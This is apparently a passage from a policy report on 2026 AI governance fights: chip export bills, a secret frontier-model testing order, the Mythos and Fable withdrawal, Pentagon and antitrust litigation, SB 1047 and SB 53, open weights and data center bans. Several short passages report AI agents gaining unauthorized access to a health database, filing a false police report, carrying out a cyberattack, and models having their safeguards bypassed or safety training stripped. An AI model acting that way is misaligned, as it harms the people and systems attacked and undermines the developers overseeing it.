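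The new names probably helped both bodies survive. The American one outlasted the Biden executive order that had given it much of its work, and the British institute continued to fund research into keeping advanced AI under human control. AI ethics advocates lost more, because work on discrimination has no obvious place in an agency devoted to security. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticises safety organisations from the ethics side, arguing that talk of an arms race and speculative catastrophes has helped the military adopt AI under weaker standards than it applies to other dangerous equipment.

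Safety advocates may also have lost some federal attention to alignment. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift in federal policy from aligning AI with human values to protecting it from outside threats such as cyberattacks. Because a model that escapes its developer's control is not an outside threat, an agency could do its security work well without ever looking for that danger.

### The campaign for chip controls

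Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Chips are therefore one of the few parts of AI that a government can count and withhold. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China. Some safety organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, have pushed for tighter controls, hoping to slow developers whom American rules can't reach. A system for locating chips could also one day help countries check that others are keeping a treaty.

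Trump at first loosened controls on chip exports. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would rescind a broader Biden rule, and the administration later let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to China. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove a chip measure called the GAIN AI Act from the annual defense bill. Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the measure, said Nvidia had spent $5 million on the effort (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

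Banks and his allies tried again in 2026 with three bills:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips in other countries, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad.
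- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the Dutch and Japanese machines that make advanced chips, after giving allied governments 150 days to adopt matching rules.

In July, all three were set to enter the Senate's version of the defense bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Nvidia's trade association had called chip tracking "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, said in November that Nvidia's own representatives had told him it could be done (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible*, 2026).

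A scandal at Nvidia then helped the bills along. On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the banking committee, gave the last approval the bills needed to join the final package, which Congress had yet to pass. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in a bill that raised defence spending.

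The scandal was not the only reason the bills advanced, because they had secured a route through the Senate four months earlier. Safety advocates' contribution is also hard to judge, since Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three bills, had their own reasons to keep chips from China. The former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt opposed adding the bills to the NDAA. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), he argued for protecting American technology without harming the chip industry.

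For safety advocates, the bills have a large gap because they put no limits on American developers. The bills also can't recall existing models. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Chip controls could still make the next Chinese model slower or more expensive to train.

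### The order on testing frontier models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. The White House drafted an executive order on such models, abandoned a planned signing in May and issued a revised version on June 2. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its wider release. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the final order allowed up to 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

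Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies develop classified tests of how well models can attack computer systems. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. This early access is meant to help organisations such as utilities use the model to strengthen their defences.

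The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. This was a big change, since Trump had rescinded Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. Safety advocates had asked for such tests for years, but officials apparently changed their minds within weeks because of Mythos.

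The order still falls well short of what the advocates want. Companies can refuse to take part, and the tests cover hacking but not biological weapons or loss of control. The Congressional Research Service also warns that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The draft Great American AI Act, a federal response to these models, would put security testing into law.

Outsiders also know little about how the system works. The agencies had until August 1 to design the framework, but the administration still hadn't published it by October 13, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the public didn't know which models it covered. The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued for information about it, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. Some secrecy is reasonable, because published hacking tests could help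 attackers and let developers train models to pass them, but that doesn't explain why the procedure itself should be secret.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On June 12, ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the administration imposed one on Anthropic alone. Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including foreigners inside the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic said it couldn't identify and block foreign users at short notice, so it turned off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone.

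According to press reports cited in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another American company had told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use their hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other companies' models had them too. On June 26 Lutnick let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

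The June 2 order hadn't prevented this because its disclaimer applied only to the order's own section on frontier models. Lutnick relied on a 2018 export control law and on rules against helping foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown, a law firm, doubts that the law or the rules reach that far. The Commerce Department had long told companies that using software over the internet was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

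Safety advocates could draw some encouragement from the episode. It showed that the American government can take a frontier model off the market within hours, and that the threat of a continued ban can get a developer to add safeguards. But the letter dealt with foreigners' access, so if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the model.

The government also hadn't published the order or explained why it had chosen Anthropic, which led some people to suspect a grudge, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Without broader safety rules, the article added, officials may have no tool except private orders to individual companies. Such orders may also make companies more willing to accept rules. By late June some people in the industry wanted a return to Biden-style regulation,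 according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon under contract but prohibited their use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that term, and the company refused. On March 3 Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the court's opinion.

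Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's actions. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under a 2018 procurement law. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in the continued use of Claude.

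On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In November, Samuel Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

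The Pentagon has a serious argument that armed forces can't easily depend on a supplier that might object to how they use its product in a war. Many people would also rather have elected leaders than a company decide which weapons are acceptable. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. But safety advocates generally want developers to keep the ability to correct a model after selling it. If the ruling stands, other companies that want defence contracts will have a reason to give up both that ability and any limits on use.

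### The argument from competition with China

Opponents of AI regulation also appeal to national security, arguing that if safety rules slow American companies, China will build the most powerful AI first. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes AI companies making similar arguments to the White House. Amazon, for instance, wrote that American security interests were "best served by policies that enhance technological dynamism and open markets". The essay objects that this language presents a choice with several reasonable answers as a question of national survival.

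The argument is strongest against a long pause that only American companies observe. It is weaker against testing, because a developer can keep training its next model while the NSA spends 30 days testing the last one. Since 2023, China has required many public chatbots to pass a government security assessment, mainly to control political content, and its developers have remained competitive.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models when an AI race becomes dangerous. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures its hostility to the rival.

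Suppose two teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ to the rival. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the rival. Overtaking therefore pays if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can't choose a higher s than that without giving the rival a reason to overtake it.

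In an invented example with a lead of 0.3 and hostility of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If hostility rises to 0.75, the safety level falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. Chip controls that widened the lead to 0.45 would then bring the safety level back to 0.6. The controls could make the race safer by increasing the American lead, or more dangerous by making China more hostile. When the three chip bills moved forward in July, the Chinese embassy called on the United States to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies". The model also assumes that the leader will use its advantage to improve safety, which a company with competitors at home may not do.

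### Can governments secure AI without a race?

Critics of security framing think it speeds up AI development and shuts out the public. They can point to the unpublished framework, the secret letter and Trump's stated aim of "global AI dominance". *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that the June order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking.

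Others reply that only governments can secure frontier AI. A company can't arrest spies, and it seldom has the intelligence to identify which foreign agency is attacking it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes five levels of protection. They thought a company would probably need help from national security agencies to reach the highest, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. But the Congressional Research Service warns that if the government collected sensitive details about models in federal systems, those systems would become a target.

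The reply justifies government help and some secrecy, but not secret rules. Officials can hide the method for bypassing a safeguard and still publish the threshold for reviewing a model and the number of releases they delayed. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish a control with technical criteria for all developers instead of writing to one company.

Better evidence could settle part of the dispute. If companies need the agencies' help, we would expect those that accept it to resist simulated attacks by government hackers better than similar companies that don't. If framing AI as a security issue mainly speeds up the race, we would expect developers to spend less time testing each model before release, even as chip controls widen the American lead. An inspector with a security clearance could also test other companies' models with the attack that led to the June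 letter. If those models failed in the same way and their developers had received no letter, the case that officials singled out Anthropic would be much stronger.

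## Big Tech critics, civil liberties groups and open-source developers

Secret orders to individual companies also worry civil liberties groups, which want public rules for any government power over software. Anti-monopoly groups fear large AI companies will help write safety rules that small rivals can't afford to follow. Developers who publish their models fear the rules will make publishing too risky. Many people in all three groups distrust the leading AI companies as much as safety advocates do.

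### Do safety rules protect large companies?

Groups such as Public Citizen and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, want AI companies to pay for the harm they cause and disclose more about their systems. Safety advocates agree, but some also want the government to license powerful models. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that Congress should create a licensing agency, and critics replied that licences would protect OpenAI from competition. The Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest* argues that AI monopolies can capture regulators and use the rules to entrench themselves. It proposes breaking up dominant platforms and building public computing resources.

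Suppose a safety law costs each developer $5 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 10%. Legislators can exempt the start-up with a threshold. But a threshold based only on computing operations will cover smaller companies as computing gets cheaper, so a revenue threshold protects them better.

The accusation that safety rules benefit incumbents is weakest when the incumbents oppose the rules, as Google, Meta and OpenAI did in California in 2024. It is stronger when a company negotiates its own exemption, as Anthropic did with Adam's Law.

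Critics also look at who pays for safety advocacy. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led an early investment round in Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, also invested. Anthropic now funds political groups that favour regulation. A law that slowed Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic could make some of these people richer. The Future of Life Institute's proposed ban on superintelligence would stop Anthropic too, so it is poor evidence of favouritism. But a narrower bill from a group with such donors deserves more scrutiny.

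### An antitrust exemption for slowing down

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two AI companies that agreed to delay their next models for safety tests would also be agreeing not to compete for a while. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding because it thought low prices would lead to unsafe buildings.

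Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (June 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. The question became urgent in September, when an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity and several company heads said AI development should slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes Dario Amodei's plan for common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, coordinated with government help. Amodei thought some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, but Sam Altman replied that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

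On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, and doesn't allege that the executives' safety concerns are fake, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and the request united critics who rarely agree. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), writing from an anti-monopoly position, called the request "a ruse"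 in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, though they also proposed a structure for safety talks.

Supporters of an antitrust exemption worry that fear of prosecution alone will keep cautious companies from cooperating. An article in Lawfare suggests copying the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, polled antitrust experts and found little support for a special exemption. Most respondents preferred guidance, such as a letter from the Justice Department saying whether it would challenge a particular plan. One warned that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

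Guidance may be enough to let companies share a method of hacking a model, but an agreement on release dates is much closer to what antitrust law forbids. The government could avoid the problem by setting the pace itself, though it may not yet have the means. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have asked the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. Anti-monopoly groups could accept a public limit more easily than a private agreement because officials would write and enforce the limit.

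### The fight over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and later created a for-profit company under the non-profit's control. In December 2024 it proposed to end that control. The plan needed approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and OpenAI had to finish by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion funding round, Fortune reported. Opponents could therefore focus on persuading two officials, and the deadline helped them.

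In spring 2025 a coalition of California non-profits, foundations and labor groups appealed to the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Former OpenAI employees and AI scientists made a separate appeal. The coalition mainly wanted the wealth of OpenAI's non-profit to serve the public, while safety advocates wanted the non-profit to keep the power to stop dangerous development. They could ask for the same decision without agreeing on which concern mattered more.

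OpenAI said in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in charge. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* argued that the revised plan kept the appearance of non-profit control but weakened it in practice. The non-profit could still fire the company's directors, but would lose direct ownership and day-to-day control. The attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead that October, after OpenAI agreed that the company's directors would consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety questions.

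The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake worth about $130 billion. It shares all but one board member with the company and doesn't have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. Because of this overlap, the foundation that charities got isn't independent, and the formal safeguard that safety advocates got depends on nearly the same people who run the business.

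During the campaign OpenAI subpoenaed several of its critics. In August 2025 it served separate subpoenas on Encode and the group's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*. According to Calvin's account in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, OpenAI demanded all his private communications about California's SB 53, and a sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena at dinnertime. The Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee, had organised a letter about the restructuring that gathered more than 10,000 signatures, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. OpenAI sent it a similar demand, which covered its communications with journalists.

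OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said the subpoenas were part of the company's legal dispute with Elon Musk. He told critics that Encode had sided with Musk and that OpenAI wanted to find conflicts of interest or ties to competitors (The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*). Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI's restructuring, so questions about his money were relevant. It is much less clear why the dispute required Calvin's messages about a California bill. Whatever the company's motive, answering such a demand is also expensive for a group with one employee.

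### Public Citizen's suit to halt frontier development

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, another group that OpenAI had subpoenaed, helped bring a much more ambitious case on November 12, 2026. Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco state court. The plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable models, and to stop AI systems from directing research into such models (EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026)).

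The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) starts with the Hugging Face attack, then lists other incidents, including an AI agent's unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also uses the companies' own warnings as evidence against them, whereas ethics critics have long complained that such warnings work as advertising. For example, it cites Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

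California's unfair competition law lets private groups seek a court order against an unlawful business practice if they have lost money or property because of it. In *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Swenson (2026) reports that the plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. The state's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. Safety advocates may therefore be able to sue in California without an injured parent or author as a co-plaintiff.

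The plaintiffs will find it much harder to win a freeze. Judges usually fit an order to a proven violation, and a cyberattack by one company's agents doesn't obviously justify stopping all new models at five companies. California filed its own suit against OpenAI four days later, relying on the same law and the state's nuisance statute. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is more conventional because it focuses on one company and one attack, which OpenAI's safeguards allegedly should have prevented.

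As of November 13, no court had ruled on the non-profits' claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). AI companies face an antitrust lawsuit for allegedly agreeing to slow down, as well as the non-profits' lawsuit for refusing to stop. If the non-profits won, the companies would be following a court order rather than an agreement with each other, which would give them a good defense against the antitrust claim.

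The suit has already united an old consumer group and a safety organisation behind one demand. In September the Alliance for Secure AI wanted something more measured than Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, but two months later it asked a court for a freeze.

### The People's AI Action Plan

Public Citizen had joined a very different alliance in July 2025, when more than 90 organisations launched the People's AI Action Plan as an alternative to President Trump's AI plan. The coalition later grew to more than 130 organisations, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *People's AI Action Plan* (2025). Launch members included the Service Employees International Union, the American Federation of Teachers, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Timnit Gebru's research institute, DAIR.

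The AI Now Institute's published launch list included no organisation concerned mainly with catastrophic risk. Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety were all absent. The plan called for good jobs, clean energy, safe online spaces for children, relief from technology monopolies, and for communities to be able to reject some uses of AI altogether. It didn't mention losing control of advanced AI. The list doesn't show whether safety groups declined to join or weren't invited.

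Some members have since worked with safety advocates anyway. Eight months later, the teachers' union and Public Citizen supported the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Avoiding concentration of power is one of the declaration's five themes, as Dawn notes, so these groups didn't need to change their view of Big Tech to sign it.

### Civil liberties objections

A company that wants to stop people from using its chatbot to design a weapon has to examine what they type. If 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users were dangerous, a filter that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others would flag 99 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones. Only about one flagged user in 1,000 would be a real threat. The harm to people wrongly flagged is small if the filter only refuses to answer, but serious if the company reports them to the police.

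In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained certain large AI models. Few private individuals could afford enough computing power to trigger a report, but civil liberties groups worry that officials could later lower the threshold or use the records for something else.

They also object to secrecy. Protect Democracy, for example, sued over the unpublished rules for testing frontier models. Safety advocates, however, want to keep some test results from attackers.

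Limits on publishing code recall the fight over encryption in the 1990s, when the American government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and in 1999 a federal appeals court panel held that his source code was protected speech. The court later withdrew that decision so that it could rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules. Courts haven't settled whether a model's weights, which people can't read as text, deserve the same protection.

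None of these objections applies to making companies disclose risks or protecting employees who report them. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor known for defending freedom on the internet, supported SB 1047 and represented former OpenAI employees who wanted a right to warn the public. EPIC and the Center for Democracy & Technology opposed the proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, and their opposition also helped preserve the states' power to pass safety rules.

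### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut it down. The developer would then have had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

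The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill, as did Elon Musk and the National Organization for Women, which later joined the People's AI Action Plan. One of the bill's three sponsors worked on economic power, so not all of its supporters were worried about extinction. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* described the bill as an attempt to impose "baseline documentation and review requirements" on the largest companies.

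Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. OpenAI argued that Congress, rather than the states, should regulate frontier models. Eight California Democrats in Congress asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill. The AI scientists Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng warned that it would hurt academic and open-source research.

Most open-source developers would never have spent $100 million on a model. Even Meta's largest open model that year took only about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than 40% of the threshold. Their stronger objection was that many of them build on models published by large companies, which might stop publishing models if they were held responsible for what others did with them. In 2023, researchers had removed the safety training from one of Meta's models for less than $200.

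Wiener changed the bill to meet some of these concerns. Developers no longer had to shut down copies of a model outside their control, and anyone who spent at least $10 million modifying a model became responsible for the result. In August, partly at Anthropic's suggestion, legislators dropped a proposed state agency and criminal penalties for false statements, and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm occurred. Anthropic then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. But the main open-source objection remained, because a developer still had to take reasonable care against cheap modifications like the $200 one.

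Newsom wrote in his veto message that SB 1047 regulated models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He thought a small, specialised model could be just as dangerous, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. AI ethics researchers make a similar complaint about computing thresholds. Newsom's argument would have justified a broader bill, but he also wanted to protect an industry that is important to California.

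### How SB 53 and the RAISE Act changed the terms

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to recommend rules for frontier models. They favoured transparency, whistleblower protections and outside checks on companies' claims. Wiener used much of their report in SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature's leaders agreed to rewrite it to resemble SB 53. The act takes effect in January 2027.

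| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in revenue | Similar to SB 53 |
| Before release | A safety plan and tests; no release at unreasonable risk | A published safety framework and a report on each new model | Similar to SB 53 |
| Compulsory outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
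| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million for each violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Neither of the newer laws prohibits releasing a dangerous model or requires companies to identify their cloud customers, so they leave out much of what open-source developers and civil liberties groups had objected to. The revenue threshold also partly addresses the concern that regulation favors incumbents.

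Several opponents of SB 1047 later shifted their positions. Li helped write the recommendations, and Meta called SB 53 a positive step. Kwon said OpenAI hadn't opposed SB 53 and had only asked for consistency with other standards. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI and Anthropic also spoke well of the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it. Andreessen Horowitz still objected to states taking the lead.

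Safety advocates conceded a lot for this. Under SB 53 a company largely writes its own safety standards, and a $1 million fine is small for a business with billions in revenue. The law's definition of a critical incident covers a loss of control that injures or kills someone, but an attack that only damages computers may not count unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that increased the risk of catastrophe. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law. The state can amend SB 53 because it became law, which SB 1047 never did.

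### The dispute over open weights

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights so that anyone can run and change the model. Safety advocates who want to limit this practice stress that publication can't be undone. When officials objected to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, the company switched both models off within hours. If it had published their weights, thousands of people could have kept using them and stripped out the safeguards.

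The same episode gives supporters of open weights one of their best arguments. One letter to one company cut off every customer, including people who used the models to defend computer systems. On July 24, 32 technology companies and industry organisations released a statement against "premature restrictions" on open weights. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the signers warned that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and puts critical technology in too few hands. They also argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find flaws in models they can inspect. They admitted that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

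Some of the signers have an obvious interest. Nvidia, which led the campaign, sells chips to people who run open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing from the first list (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*), but OpenAI signed soon afterwards (TechRadar, *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*). Absence from the list doesn't prove that Anthropic and Google want restrictions, though both sell access to closed models and would face less competition if open ones disappeared.

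Much of the disagreement is about marginal risk, meaning how much harm a published model makes possible beyond what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and other models. An American ban on publication achieves little if a similar model is already available from China, but publishing the first model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen could be a permanent mistake. Both sides can accept this test and still disagree about a particular model, because nobody can measure the added risk precisely before release.

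The main safety proposals of 2026, a ban on superintelligence and a compulsory test before release, would apply to every developer. But a failed test would be a bigger setback for an open developer, because a closed developer can add a filter and release the model anyway, while users of an open model can delete the filter. Anti-monopoly groups would rather spread access to AI through public computing and shared data, and civil liberties groups want strong evidence of danger before the government restricts publication.

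Technical work may narrow the gap. In 2025 researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a group that publishes open models, removed material on dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model resisted extensive attempts to teach it that material afterwards, although it could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Before OpenAI published an open model that August, it trained copies to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking to see what an attacker could achieve. An outside laboratory could run the same test on any open model before release, but a law would still have to specify who could block publication if the model failed.

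## Opponents of data centers and environmental groups

A town council can often refuse permission for a data center that would train or run AI models, although it can't stop a company from publishing a model. Some safety advocates who want to slow AI development have therefore taken an interest in the residents, farmers and environmental groups who oppose data centers, mostly for other reasons.

### Local opponents and their tools

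The number of active groups opposing data centers in the United States rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 a few months later, according to Fortune (2026). Some belong to national environmental networks. Waging Nonviolence (2026) describes how the climate group 350 Seattle and other local activists spent months persuading Seattle to pause data center construction. Seattle was the largest American city to do so at the time.

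*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists water and electricity use, loss of land, and noise from cooling systems and generators among voters' worries. Some sites also burn gas or diesel for power, which pollutes the air nearby. Electricity bills can rise well beyond the neighbourhood, because a utility that builds power lines for a data center may spread the cost over all its customers.

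Local governments can ban data centers by ordinance, keep them a set distance from homes, or pause approvals while they write new rules, as the AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* explains. They can also refuse to rezone land for them. The firm Relae counted 16 projects that community opposition stopped in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and blocked four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

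### The votes of November 3

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and took the restrictive side in 40. They approved 27 measures to limit or oppose data centers and defeated 13 that favored them (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

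Ohio had 21 of the measures, Illinois seven, Maine four and Kansas three. California, Florida, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota and Wisconsin had one each. Five of the successful measures were complete bans and twelve were partial bans, some of which cover only large data centers. Grove City, Ohio, will now require voter approval for any development that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts or needs over half a million gallons of water daily, according to Bonatesta.

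Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding, and most reached the ballot in places where people were already arguing about a project, so the results don't measure national opinion. But opposition extends beyond those places. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centers.

### State and federal pauses

Maine's legislature passed the first statewide pause on new data centers in 2026, but the governor vetoed it, as Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) notes. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, then imposed one by executive order on July 14, suspending state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, for up to a year.

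Texas followed in August, when Republican Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centers seeking to connect to the state's power grid and halted approvals until it was finished (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reports that the order could delay about 300 large projects but did not cover many others. In September, Abbott also stopped environmental permits for data centers. The grid operator said its audit could last until December.

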